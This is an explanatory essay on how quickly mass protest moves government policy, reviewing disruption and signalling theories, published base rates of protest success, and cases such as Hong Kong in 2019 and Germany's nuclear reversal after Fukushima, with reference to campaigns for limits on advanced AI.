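# How quickly public mobilisation changes national policy: the historical record and what it suggests for advanced AI

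## How protest moves a government, and how to measure the speed

Governments occasionally drop a policy within days of a mass protest. Much more often, the policy stays the same, or it changes years later and for several other reasons as well. Social scientists have offered two main explanations of why governments give in to protest, and separate research on policymaking helps explain why even a willing government can be slow. Speed matters to campaigners who want international limits on advanced AI, many of whom believe there is little time left to get them.

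### What counts as a change, and when

Mobilisation means large numbers of people acting together in public to press a demand, whether they march, strike, walk out, sign petitions or phone their representatives. A concession is a statement or act by which a government gives protesters some of what they ask. In *Friday on my mind*, a study of protest in predominantly Muslim countries, Butcher and Pinckney (2022) count a public promise as a concession even if the government never carries it out. In May 2001, for example, Algeria's President Abdelaziz Bouteflika answered protests in a mainly Berber region by promising constitutional status for the Berber language and an inquiry into police violence. They count these promises as a concession, just as they count the Yemeni government's sacking of a key military commander on the day that protesters demanded a restructuring of the army.

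A reversal is narrower, in that the government drops or undoes a policy it had adopted or was about to adopt. A binding decision is an act with legal force, such as a vote in parliament, a signed regulation or the formal withdrawal of a bill. A change is lasting if it still holds a year or more later. Butcher and Pinckney regard short-term concessions as necessary but not sufficient for long-term impact, which is a good reason to record separate dates for the announcement, the binding act and the later check.

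The 2019 Hong Kong protests against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China show how far apart those dates can be.

| What to time | Hong Kong, 2019 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger to mass protest | First reading of the bill on 3 April, to the march of 9 June | 67 days |
| Mass protest to announcement | 9 June, to the suspension of the bill on 15 June | 6 days |
| Announcement to binding act | 15 June, to formal withdrawal in the legislature on 23 October | 130 days |
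| Did it hold a year or more later? | The bill had not come back, but in June 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that lets mainland courts try some Hong Kong cases | |

The government took six days to respond, if we count to the announcement that it would suspend the bill. Protesters did not consider this a success, because a suspended bill can return, and an even larger crowd came out the next day. The city's leader, Carrie Lam, did not promise full withdrawal until 4 September. The starting date is also a matter of judgement. Counting from an earlier march on 28 April, which organisers said drew 130,000 people, adds six weeks to the wait for an announcement.

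### Disruption

Protest harms a government each day it lasts. Strikes cut output, crowds block roads and airports, and ministers who cannot keep order lose authority. These harms are called disruption costs. Giving in has concession costs: the government loses the policy it abandons and encourages further demands. Luders, who studied the American civil rights movement, argued that the relative size of these two costs largely predicts how the target of a protest will respond.

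The political scientists Klein and Regan score protests on two scales, disruption costs and concession costs. The disruption score runs from 1 to 9 and rises with the size and length of a protest and the importance of its location. A three-day protest by 12,000 people in the capital scores high, while a one-day protest by 75 people in another major city scores low. The concession score runs from 1 to 5 and depends on what the protesters demand, whether they have demanded it before and whether they use violence. A peaceful demonstration against a land reform scores near the bottom, and repeated, violent demands to change the political system score at the top. In Klein and Regan's 2018 article, *Dynamics of political protests*, governments tended to accommodate protesters when disruption costs were high and to use coercion when concession costs were high.

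A government facing protest can use force as well as wait or yield. Klein and Regan followed Iran day by day from 28 December 2017. On the first day, both scores were fairly low and the police made arrests, their usual practice. On the second day, both scores rose and the police also beat protesters. By the third day, crowds were calling for Ayatollah Khamenei and President Rouhani to resign, which raised the concession score to its maximum. The security forces opened fire that day, and killed protesters from 31 December to 2 January. On 3 January, both scores fell and the security forces went back to dispersing crowds. One week in one country proves little, but it shows why a bigger protest is not always more successful, because the government has more reason to fight if the demand grows along with the crowd.

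In Hong Kong, the demand threatened the government less and the disruption was severe. Klein argued that once protesters had repeatedly occupied and shut down the international airport, the economic loss made the government much more likely to accommodate them, because it had few other options besides full-scale repression.

### Signalling

Some very disruptive protests win nothing, so disruption alone does not determine whether a government concedes. Butcher and Pinckney point to Bahrain in 2011, where the protests were among the largest ever in proportion to population. The protesters came mostly from the Shia majority, whom the Sunni-dominated government already excluded from power, so the government learned little from the crowds. Egypt after the 2013 coup was similar, with large and disruptive protests that drew mainly on the Muslim Brotherhood and its affiliates. Neither government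 conceded. In Tunisia, before President Ben Ali fell in 2011, no more than tens of thousands protested in the capital, but they included trade unionists, women's organisations, youth groups and religious parties. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the cases also differed in other ways, such as the help Bahrain's rulers had from Saudi troops.

On the signalling account, a protest works by giving a government new information about how widely people oppose it. This requires opposition to have been hidden beforehand, and *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains how it could be. In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference about who should rule and a public one, and the two can differ. People choose the public stance that gives them the most total satisfaction from reputation, which improves as more people openly take the same side, and integrity, which suffers as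 the stance moves away from their private view. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice in millions makes no difference to it. So while the opposition looks small, most people who dislike the government keep quiet, and as the opposition appears to grow, people with milder and milder objections speak up.

A slight increase in one person's willingness to protest can bring everyone out against a government that seemed secure. In an invented example, ten people will each protest once a certain number of others are already protesting, and those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with the 0 protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two others. If one of the 2s becomes a 1, that person joins the first. The two of them bring out the person whose number is still 2, those three bring out the person with the 3, and so on until all ten are protesting.

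Kuran supports this with a record of failed predictions. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador cabled home, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious." Kuran notes that such events look inevitable afterwards because the upheaval reveals hidden grievances. Hindsight can distort accounts of any fast reversal in the same way.

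The best-known application is to East Germany. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) outlines the events. In June 1953 half a million East Germans revolted and the regime put them down by force, after which there were no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Then people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994), which covers 42 Monday demonstrations up to 1991, describes the marches as an informational cascade. Each turnout revealed to everyone a little more of what people had privately known about the regime, and that affected who came the following week. On this reading, a government responds to the gap between the turnout it expected and the turnout it sees, so moderates count for more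 than committed opponents, who are expected to attend.

Lohmann also found that the demonstrations died away slowly once they had little new information left to reveal. This fits the signalling explanation well, though by then the marchers had also won most of their original demands. A rival explanation is that reform in Moscow under Mikhail Gorbachev had made protest less dangerous, and both factors could easily have contributed.

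Kuran and Lohmann were explaining the collapse of regimes that punished dissent. In a democracy, ministers usually know from opinion polls roughly how many people dislike a bill, so a march is probably less of a surprise than the protests in Leipzig were. But ministers can still learn from it how strongly people feel and whether the protesters include the government's own voters.

### A worked example

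Both accounts fit into one simple calculation. The numbers below are invented, and the units can stand for any mix of money, votes and authority.

Suppose a government loses d for each day a protest continues and expects the protest to last T more days. If it concedes, it loses C from the policy change itself and E from encouraging further demands. The government concedes when dT is greater than C + E. Let d = 3, C = 20 and E = 5, so that the government loses 25 by conceding.

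| Days of protest the government still expects | Cost of holding out | Cost of conceding | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | Hold out |
| 8 | 24 | 25 | Hold out |
| 9 | 27 | 25 | Concede |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | Concede |

At first the government expects the protest to end in 4 days, so it refuses to give in. This is often sensible, because many protests end within days. Then a march draws far more people than the government expected, including some it had thought were supporters. It now expects the protest to last 10 more days, so it gives in.

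Pressure on a government may build throughout a long protest, even though outsiders see no change until it suddenly concedes. The tipping point is 25 divided by 3, so the government holds out until it expects the protest to last a little over 8 further days. Its estimate could rise from 4 days to 8 without changing what it does. Past losses do not affect the decision. A government that has sat through three weeks of protest has lost 63, far more than the 25 it would have lost by conceding, but it will still hold out if it thinks the crowd will go home in 4 days.

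Protesters can reach the tipping point in other ways. If only 4 days of protest are expected, a daily cost above 6.25 would be enough. Closing an airport works by raising the daily cost. A more modest demand would also be enough if it lowered C from 20 to 6, since 6 + 5 is less than 12.

The encouragement cost E can also decide whether the government concedes. If E is 15, the government holds out even when it expects 10 days, since 30 is less than 35. *Concessions and Information Cascades in Autocracies* (Kishishita, Takagi and Tung, 2019) gives a formal model of the fear that concessions encourage more protest, based on Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. In Algeria in 2019, for example, protests continued after Bouteflika gave up his plan for a fifth term. But E can also be negative. *Concessions and Protest Demobilization* (de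 Vogel and Sun) argues that a promise of reform can split a movement in an autocracy. Some moderates value the promise itself and go home. The radicals want reforms carried out, but they cannot sustain a large protest alone, so they drift away too, and the ruler is then free to break the promise.

The calculation leaves out repression and treats the daily cost as constant. It also assumes that a surprise matters only by changing how long the government expects the protest to last, although a large turnout might equally make the government fear the next election. Abrupt change also does not require a surprise. *Persistent Protests* (Correa, 2022) models a leaderless protest for a policy change, and nobody in the model learns anything new about how widely people oppose the government. The government incurs a running cost c(π, t), which rises with the share of citizens protesting, π, and with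 the time the protest has lasted, t. If it concedes, it incurs a running cost q from then on. People join for the satisfaction of having taken part in a victory. Those with little to lose by protesting join early, and busier people join later.

Every protest in Correa's model follows the same course. While the crowd grows, c is below q and the government ignores it. At the peak, c reaches q, and for the first time there is a real chance, in some versions of the model a certainty, that the government concedes immediately. If it does not, people start to leave. But the protest becomes more disruptive the longer it lasts, so c can stay equal to q as the crowd shrinks, and the government may concede at any moment. We would therefore expect disruption alone, as well as signalling, to produce a long refusal followed by a sudden concession. This means we cannot tell from the suddenness of a reversal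 which of the two caused it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Protests need an occasion, which is often a shock. Political scientists call this kind of shock a focusing event, and Thomas Birkland gave the standard definition (set out in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that such harm is possible. Policymakers learn of it at practically the same time as the public, so officials have no time to prepare their account of it.

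Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which disasters will have this power, and many have little of it. School shootings in the United States draw wide attention but seldom change the law, as DeLeo and colleagues note, partly because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. By contrast, the wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months later, in August 1990. According to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), most such events change which issues dominate a field of policy, and they can lead interest groups to mobilise.

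John Kingdon, whose 1984 book introduced the term "focusing event", described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which all three come together. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this work and what followed it. A protest can quickly make a problem urgent, but a crowd cannot draft a workable regulation, so a movement has a large advantage if its proposal is already written. Critics have asked whether the framework yields testable predictions or only descriptions. The doubt is reasonable, because it is easy to find an open window after a policy has changed.

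Later scholars split the window in two, and the split matches the gap between an announcement and a binding act. In Nicole Herweg and colleagues' version, as Signé describes it, an issue first passes through an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and then through a decision window, where party numbers and vetoes determine whether it is adopted. In a 2024 revision, the agenda window produces only a commitment, which different people, skilled at bargaining and building coalitions, have to turn into policy. Protest is better suited to getting the commitment than to turning it into policy.

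Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy in most fields hardly changes for years and then shifts suddenly. In their account, which Signé also summarises, a small set of institutions and interests often holds a policy monopoly, controlling both how people understand the issue and who gets to decide it. Policy changes when outsiders break that control, for instance by taking the issue to another forum. A government therefore gives up more when it drops a settled policy than when it drops a bill introduced last month, because the settled policy has more defenders who benefit from it.

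### Why some demands take longer to meet

George Tsebelis's idea of the veto player best explains differences in minimum speed. His 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must all agree to a law, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override the president's veto. His book *Veto Players* shows that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises or as their views move further apart.

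Protesters can stop a bill by getting just one veto player to oppose it, and often the government that introduced the bill can withdraw it. This can take as little as a few hours, the time needed to call a press conference. A moratorium, a temporary official halt to some activity, can be almost as quick where a minister already has the legal power to order one.

Every veto player must approve a new law, usually one after another. Somebody must write the text, committees examine it, one or two chambers vote, and a head of state signs. In an emergency, all this can happen within days if hardly anyone objects. Otherwise the process takes months, and a single refusal can end it.

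A treaty also requires governments to agree on a text, and protest in one capital cannot force the others to do so. In most cases each state then needs approval from its own domestic veto players, and the treaty enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it. Treaties ordinarily take several years from the start of talks to become binding, and a few months is very fast.

These minimum times affect how long a change lasts as well as how soon it comes. A government that can withdraw a bill on its own can usually bring it back on its own. A law is harder to undo because the same veto players who had to agree to pass it must agree to repeal it. But months pass between the promise of a law and the vote on it, and in that time the crowd goes home and the d and T that made the government give in fall towards zero.

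## How often protest wins concessions, and how soon

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases, including the forgotten ones. Published base rates for protest range from 3% to 42%, mostly because researchers differed in what they counted and how long they allowed for a result.

### Why the published rates differ so much

*World Protests* (Ortiz, Burke and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest figure, concluding from news reports that 42% of protests in 101 countries between 2006 and 2020 achieved something. The study followed 906 episodes, each a run of protests over the same grievance, and counted each year an episode was active as one event. This gave 2,809 events, so the average episode was active for about three years.

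Their generous definition of an achievement includes any direct or indirect response, by the protesters' opponents or by society, that goes some way towards meeting the demand. A worldwide campaign against genetically modified crops counts because it succeeded in Mexico, although it failed elsewhere. Changes in public debate count too, such as the attention that Occupy Wall Street drew to inequality in 2011.

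The target of a protest affected the result much more than its subject, which made almost no difference. Protests over political representation, economic justice, civil rights and global justice all had success rates of 41% or 42%.

| Target of the protest | Share with some achievement |
| --- | --- |
| Provincial or local government | 51% |
| Corporations and employers | 46% |
| National government | 43% |
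| International Monetary Fund | 33% |
| Financial sector | 25% |
| Group of 20 | 16% |

Only 21% of global protest episodes achieved something, compared with 38% to 61% of episodes within a single region. For a campaign that wants an international agreement on AI, 21% is a better starting estimate than 42%, and most of the gains counted in that 21% were partial.

Ortiz and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of demand. A wage rise, a restored subsidy or a cancelled dam is concrete and usually leaves the existing order alone, whereas ending inequality or free trade would change it. This is plausible and fits the idea that governments give way more readily when they lose little by it. But the evidence is mainly the success rates by target, and a town council and the Group of 20 differ in more than the demands they face. Protesters' power also seems to matter a great deal, since employers'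 organisations achieved something 80% of the time and prisoners 25%.

A much lower rate comes from the Mass Mobilization data, which record the start and end of individual protests against governments. Leuschner and Hellmeier (2023), in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, found from these data that almost 10% of protests won a concession.

The 42% and the 10% do not conflict, because they count different things. A protest in the Mass Mobilization data usually lasts a few days, and only a concession by the government counts as a win. An episode in *World Protests* can last for years, and even a partial response from a company or the public counts. A low success rate per protest is also compatible with a high rate per movement. If every protest had an independent 10% chance of winning a concession, a movement that held five protests would have a 41% chance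 of winning at least one (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). This is only an illustration, since real protests are not independent, and a government that has refused four times may well refuse a fifth.

Even studies that use the same dataset can report very different rates. NAVCO 3.0 (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes) draws on newswire reports of political events in 26 countries from 1990 to 2012. Leuschner and Hellmeier studied the autocracies in it and classed about 20% of government responses as concessions. Their total included neutral responses, such as asking a third party to help settle the dispute, which were the most common kind. Governments fully accommodated the protesters in fewer than 2% of cases. Butcher and Pinckney used a different set of countries from the dataset, left out neutral responses, and found concessions on about 3% of the days on which a country had a protest.

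The 3% is probably too low, because NAVCO 3.0 counts a concession only if a news report linked it to a particular protest. For Syria in 2011, the data include the release of several activists in March after a hunger strike, but not President Bashar al-Assad's promise in April to lift a 48-year state of emergency. Butcher and Pinckney therefore used other data and a looser method, counting any conciliatory act by officials towards the opposition on the day of a protest or in the next three days. This gave a rate of 14.1%, though some of those acts surely had nothing to do with the protest.

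### Concessions before anyone marches

All these counts leave out protests that never took place because the government gave way first. Vüllers and Schwarz (2018), in *The Power of Words*, looked for such cases in Nepal between 2007 and 2010, just after its civil war. They searched two daily newspapers and found 526 announcements of protests against the government, or 814 if an announcement covering several districts is counted once for each district. In 51 of these 814 cases (6%), the government made a concession before the planned date and the organisers called off the protest.

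An announcement by a trade union was about 8 percentage points more likely to succeed than one by another organisation. Threatening a highly disruptive tactic, typically a *bandh* (a regional or national shutdown that halts transport and closes shops), raised the chance of success by about 10 points. Making a minimal demand, such as compensation or the release of prisoners, raised it by about 6 points. The number of organisations behind an announcement made no detectable difference, nor did the share of the population that an organisation could in theory mobilise.

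This suggests that the threat of disruption can move a government as well as the disruption itself, which fits the cost account. Conceding to a threat is also the fastest kind of concession. But many of the concessions were small. In most cases where ethnic organisations succeeded, the government only promised to discuss their demands, and Vüllers and Schwarz could not check whether these promises were kept. A national threat could also be counted once for each district, so the 51 cases may reflect fewer than 51 separate decisions.

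| Study | What counts as one case | What counts as a win | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ortiz and colleagues | A protest episode, which may last years | Any response that partly meets the demand | 42% |
| Leuschner and Hellmeier, NAVCO 3.0 | A government response in an autocracy | A concession or a neutral response | About 20% |
| Butcher and Pinckney, looser method | A day of protest | Any conciliatory act within three days | 14.1% |
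| Leuschner and Hellmeier, Mass Mobilization | A protest, usually lasting days | A government concession | Almost 10% |
| Vüllers and Schwarz | A protest announced for one district | A concession that led organisers to cancel | 6% |
| Butcher and Pinckney, NAVCO 3.0 | A day of protest | A concession that news reports tied to the protest | About 3% |

None of these rates gives a typical waiting time, because the researchers fixed the waiting period in advance or did not measure it. They do show fairly clearly that concessions within days are uncommon, but that partial gains over several years are not uncommon. Most of the studies count promises as concessions, so the share of protests that quickly produce a binding decision is presumably lower than any of the short-term rates.

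### Does holding out longer help?

In the Mass Mobilization data, protests that won a concession lasted almost 7 days on average, compared with 2 days for the others. We cannot conclude from this comparison that persistence wins concessions.

One problem is that the 7 days include any days after the concession. If a government gives way on day 2 and the crowd stays until day 7, the protest appears in the data as a successful week-long one, although the crowd waited only two days. Another is that governments have most reason to concede to protests they expect to last, so a well-organised movement may both last longer and win more often even if the extra days have no effect. People also stay in the streets when they sense that a concession is near. Leuschner and Hellmeier found that the gap remained after they allowed for the size and violence of protests, but organisation and public sympathy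 are hard to measure across thousands of events.

The two longest episodes in the NAVCO sample were exceptions. Protests continued for 49 days in Mexico in 1991 and for 43 days in Syria in 2012, and neither government conceded anything.

What happens after a concession is easier to study. Leuschner and Hellmeier divided 18 autocracies into small grid squares and counted protests in the same square as one episode if they were no more than seven days apart. This grouped 2,587 protests between 1991 and 2012 into 1,194 episodes. They compared weeks when a government conceded with weeks when it did not, allowing for differences in size, violence, demands, place and year.

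Each concession was associated with about 40% more protests the following week. This estimate comes from a model of the logarithm of the expected number of protests, where the coefficient on concessions was 0.334. Since e^0.334 is about 1.396, one additional concession raises the model's prediction from 5 protests to about 7.

They suggest two reasons. The first is that people in an autocracy have had little chance to organise or compare grievances, so new demands emerge once they meet in the street, and no single offer satisfies most protesters. The second is that going home is risky, because protesters can't punish a broken promise at an election and restarting a protest is harder than continuing one. The data give some support to the first reason, since demands were more varied and changeable in weeks when governments conceded.

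The 40% figure deserves some caution. Counting only the first concession in each episode, a more demanding test, gave an estimated increase of about one extra protest without control variables and about 0.4 with them, and the smaller estimate was only weakly significant. Neutral responses, such as offers of mediation, also make up most of what the study counts as concessions. Such an offer might well keep people protesting when a full surrender would have ended the protest, and full surrenders were too rare to test separately. The result does support the assumption that, in autocracies, small concessions encourage further demands, at least for a week.

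### Hong Kong, 2019

Leuschner and Hellmeier's main example is Hong Kong. The authorities had prosecuted activists after the 2014 Umbrella Movement, a campaign for free elections, so in 2019 protesters organised without leaders. At first they asked only for the withdrawal of the extradition bill. Over the following weeks their demands grew to five, including popular elections and an inquiry into police violence. Officials struggled to find anyone who could negotiate for the crowd.

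The government promised full withdrawal only 81 days after suspending the bill. By then, withdrawal met only one of the protesters' five demands, and the protests continued. Ortiz and colleagues put the number of arrests in 2019 and 2020 at about 10,000, the most for any protest in their study.

Klein rated the five demands as only a moderate threat, partly because none of them required Carrie Lam to resign. But they differed in who could grant them. Lam's government could withdraw its own bill, while free elections needed Beijing's agreement and would have weakened its control over who led the city. Full withdrawal in June might have ended the protests before the other demands took hold. We cannot know, but the 81-day delay gave those demands time to do so.

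### Do bigger protests win more?

Butcher and Pinckney found that larger protests won concessions more often in the raw data from both of their datasets. *Dynamics of political protests*, which used data from 1990 to 2014, found a link between disruption and accommodation. That link also points to this pattern, since the disruption score includes protest size.

Comparing turnout with results can overstate the effect of protest, because people are also more likely to protest when they expect to succeed. In Iran in the late 1970s, the Shah's openness to reform suggested that protest might work, which drew larger and larger crowds until he fled. A simple comparison would attribute his flight entirely to the crowds, even though his visible weakness had helped to produce them.

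Researchers can avoid the problem by finding something that changes turnout but does not otherwise affect the government's decision. Butcher and Pinckney used Fridays in predominantly Muslim countries, when many people gather at mosques and can easily go on to a protest together. In the 14 such countries in NAVCO 3.0, the average protest drew about 16,000 people on a Friday and 7,800 on other days. They then estimated the effect of this extra Friday turnout alone.

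The effect reversed sign, with the extra Friday turnout making concessions less likely. A second analysis, covering 34 countries, found the same reversal. In the NAVCO data, going from about 100 protesters to about 12,000 lowered the estimated chance of a concession by 9.5 percentage points. That drop is too large to be right, because the average chance was only about 3% and a probability cannot fall below zero. The second analysis has the same problem, with an estimated drop of 17 points from an average of 14.1%. The direction of the effect therefore deserves more attention than its size.

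Butcher and Pinckney think governments discount large Friday crowds because they expect them, and learn more from an unusually large crowd on a Tuesday. This favours the signalling account over disruption, though not decisively, because Friday protests might disrupt less where Friday is part of the weekend. When Butcher and Pinckney looked only at countries where Friday is a working day, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because they had lost more than half their observations. Friday protests also averaged 1.8 deaths, against 0.2 on other days. The researchers adjusted for deaths, but the difference suggests that the security forces may have treated Fridays differently from the start.

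They warn against concluding that large protests in general are less effective. Their result concerns one predictable source of extra turnout, in countries that are mostly not democracies. Organisers can conclude only that an annual march that draws its usual crowd probably adds little pressure, however large it is.

### The 3.5% rule

Many campaigners believe that a movement cannot fail once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who collected data with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. No campaign in the data failed when at least 3.5% of the national population actively took part at its peak. In the United States today, that would be about 12 million people.

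All of those campaigns sought to topple a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory, so the rule has no direct bearing on demands that a government change a policy while staying in office. A government often gives up far less by meeting a policy demand than by losing power, and campaigns for policy change frequently succeed with far fewer people. But an elected government can also refuse the demands of a huge march over one policy and wait for the next election.

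The rule also has exceptions. In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth identified two: a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. In Bahrain, the monarchy survived even though more than 6% of the population took part at the peak. Chenoweth also stressed that most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%, and that the figure describes past campaigns and does not guarantee that future ones will succeed. Few campaigns have ever been that large, and people flock to a movement that is about to win, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the success was caused by high participation.

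### Rain, and fourteen waves of American protest

Rain, like Fridays, offers a natural experiment, because it keeps people at home and nobody chooses where it falls. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used it in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies and a stronger local movement afterwards. They also cast more Republican votes in the November 2010 elections, and the extra votes well outnumbered the extra protesters. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies voted more conservatively.

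The Tea Party rallies had political effects, but slow ones. The election came almost nineteen months later, and in the meantime the Affordable Care Act, which the movement fiercely opposed, became law. Protest can also move votes in the direction its participants least want. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow used rainfall to study protests in the United States in 1968 and found that violent ones probably moved white voters towards the Republicans, by between 1.5% and 7.9%.

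This use of rain works only if rain affects votes solely through turnout at the protest. Jonathan Mellon has catalogued nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might also affect votes. The method is also hard to use in poorer countries, where the upkeep of weather stations can depend on local politics, as Butcher and Pinckney point out.

Gethin and Pons (2024) reached a more discouraging result in a broader study, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*. Using a nearly complete database of American protests from 2017 to 2022, they identified 14 waves, on subjects including gun control, immigration, gender equality and the environment. They tracked online interest, opinion surveys, election results and the policies politicians proposed and adopted, before and after each wave began. They also compared places with many protests to those with few.

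The protests generated a lot of internet activity but had very little other effect. The only clear exception was the wave that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which increased support for the Democratic Party and led legislators to do more on racial issues. An earlier version of the paper by Gethin and Pons also found that the Floyd protests changed people's views on racial discrimination. That version describes the lack of effect from the other waves as "precise", meaning that the data could rule out all but small effects on opinion and voting. Protests generally caused no backlash unless they became violent.

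Gethin and Pons suggest that the Floyd protests worked because they broke the rules of orderly demonstration. This may be right, but these protests were the only success among fourteen waves, and they were unusual in other ways. They were very large, they followed a killing that millions had watched on video, and they took place during a pandemic that had closed schools and workplaces. One success is not enough to tell which of these factors mattered.

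Looking only at votes and legislation might also miss some changes. In *The George Floyd Effect*, Roman, Fredriksson and colleagues use data from four American cities to argue that the protests and the public scrutiny around them changed how the police behaved. Police departments can change their practices without waiting for a legislature, so we would expect them to respond quickly.

The results of the rainfall studies and the fourteen waves can be reconciled, because the researchers selected protests differently. A rainfall study compares places with more and fewer protesters at one event, often one that scholars picked because it already looked important. Gethin and Pons included every large wave in the period, whether or not it is remembered. *Do protests work?*, a critical review of the most rigorous research on protest outcomes, puts the likelihood that protests work in some contexts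 at 90%, but expresses uncertainty about how far the results apply elsewhere. This seems about right, since the better evidence shows that protest sometimes matters, mostly through opinion and elections, but does not establish how often a new movement can expect to have an effect.

In 2023, Apollo Academic Surveys and the research group Social Change Lab surveyed 120 academics who study protest and related subjects. About seven in ten thought disruptive tactics were effective for a cause that was already well known and widely supported. Only about three in ten thought so for a cause that was well known but unpopular. The survey measured opinion, and people who choose to study movements may think them more important than others do. It also asked about effectiveness in general, not about the odds of winning a particular concession or how long that would take.

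### Why famous successes mislead

People remember successful protests more than failed ones, so they can overestimate how often protest works. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 protests win a concession, and that half of the successes but only 2% of the failures become well known. Someone who learns about protest from history books and the news will then have heard of 50 successes and 18 failures, and will think that protest works 74% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

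Statistical studies reduce this bias but do not remove it. They mostly rely on news reports, which favour large and violent protests in major cities. NAVCO 3.0 covers only countries that had major protest movements or armed conflicts. The studies miss small protests that failed unnoticed, which makes the published rates too high. They also miss threats that worked before a protest began, as in Nepal, which pushes the rates down. It is hard to say which error is larger.

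The same bias affects explanations of why some protests won quickly. Even if every fast success involved a large crowd, a simple demand and a recent shock, those features may not explain the success, because hundreds of failures, which a list of successes leaves out, may have shared them. The marches of February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq were among the largest in history and had a simple demand, but the invasion began the following month.

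## Germany's nuclear reversal after Fukushima, 2011

On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extra operating years that her coalition had granted Germany's reactors months before. Seven reactors were offline within the week, and in June parliament voted to close all seventeen. Germany had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements in the world, but the biggest marches came twelve days after Merkel's announcement, so most of the movement's influence on the reversal must have come from what it had done earlier.

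### The 2002 phase-out and the 2010 extension

Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and gave each existing reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce. The average reactor lifetime under these allowances was 32 years, according to *After Fukushima*, a history by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. A reactor had to close once it used up its allowance, but there was no final date, and a company could transfer an allowance to a newer plant.

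Merkel's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2009, wanted to keep the reactors as a "bridging technology" until renewable energy could replace them. In late 2010 it extended their lives by 12 years on average.

Opponents had protested all year. In April, a 120-kilometre human chain linked two reactors in the north, and police put turnout at "clearly more than 100,000", the broadcaster DW reported. Nearly 100,000 people marched in Berlin in September, according to Schlench's *Fast 100.000 Atomkraftgegner demonstrieren in Berlin* (2010). A protest in Munich in October drew almost 50,000 people by the organisers' count and 25,000 by the police count, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Anti-nuclear protest in Munich*. The coalition still passed the extension, bypassing the Bundesrat, the upper house, where it had no majority.

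The campaign group .ausgestrahlt observed in its winter newsletter, *Rundbrief 11* (2011), that German protest movements had usually faded once parliament had voted. The anti-nuclear movement, however, kept going, with weekly protests in more than 60 towns. The group reasoned that the states' nuclear regulators could make old reactors unprofitable by demanding expensive safety work, so it shifted its focus to Baden-Württemberg, which had two nuclear plants and an election at the end of March. It called for a human chain on 12 March, two weeks before the election, from the Neckarwestheim plant to the state capital, Stuttgart.

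### From safety review to shutdown

The earthquake struck on Friday 11 March. The human chain went ahead the next day, hours after an explosion tore apart a reactor building at Fukushima. DW reported a turnout of over 40,000, while an interviewer for the public broadcaster ARD (2011) gave a figure of 60,000. The same day, Merkel promised a safety review of every German nuclear plant, but said that the plants faced no threat from an earthquake or tidal wave on that scale.

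Merkel committed to little more in the ARD interview on Sunday evening. Asked whether she should shut the oldest reactors at once, she said they could not run another day if there were signs they were unsafe, but that all German plants were safe as far as anyone knew. When the interviewer suggested that voters would desert her if she did nothing, she replied that her government did not make policy around each state election and that the organisers had set the date of the protest long before.

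Less than a day later, she announced a three-month moratorium on the lifetime extension.

The state parliament of Hesse later questioned many of those involved, and their testimony in *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016) describes a good deal of improvisation. Foreign minister Guido Westerwelle, who led the junior coalition party, used the word "moratorium" in a radio interview on Monday morning, before the government had settled what it would cover. Suspending the extension would have returned the reactors to their 2002 allowances, which only Neckarwestheim 1 had used up. But at her press conference that afternoon, Merkel seems to have assumed that all the oldest plants would be affected. On Tuesday she corrected herself and announced that the seven oldest reactors would go offline for safety checks.

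The moratorium had grown overnight from one reactor to seven, though two of the seven were already idle. Brunsbüttel had hardly run since 2007, and Biblis B, in Hesse, was down for maintenance.

### How a chancellor could act in three days

A chancellor cannot suspend an act of parliament simply by announcing a suspension, as the Social Democrats objected the same day in *Kein Moratorium ohne Gesetz* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2011). At around midday on Monday, Gerald Hennenhöfer, a senior environment ministry official, proposed using section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows regulators to order a temporary shutdown if a plant's condition could endanger life, health or property.

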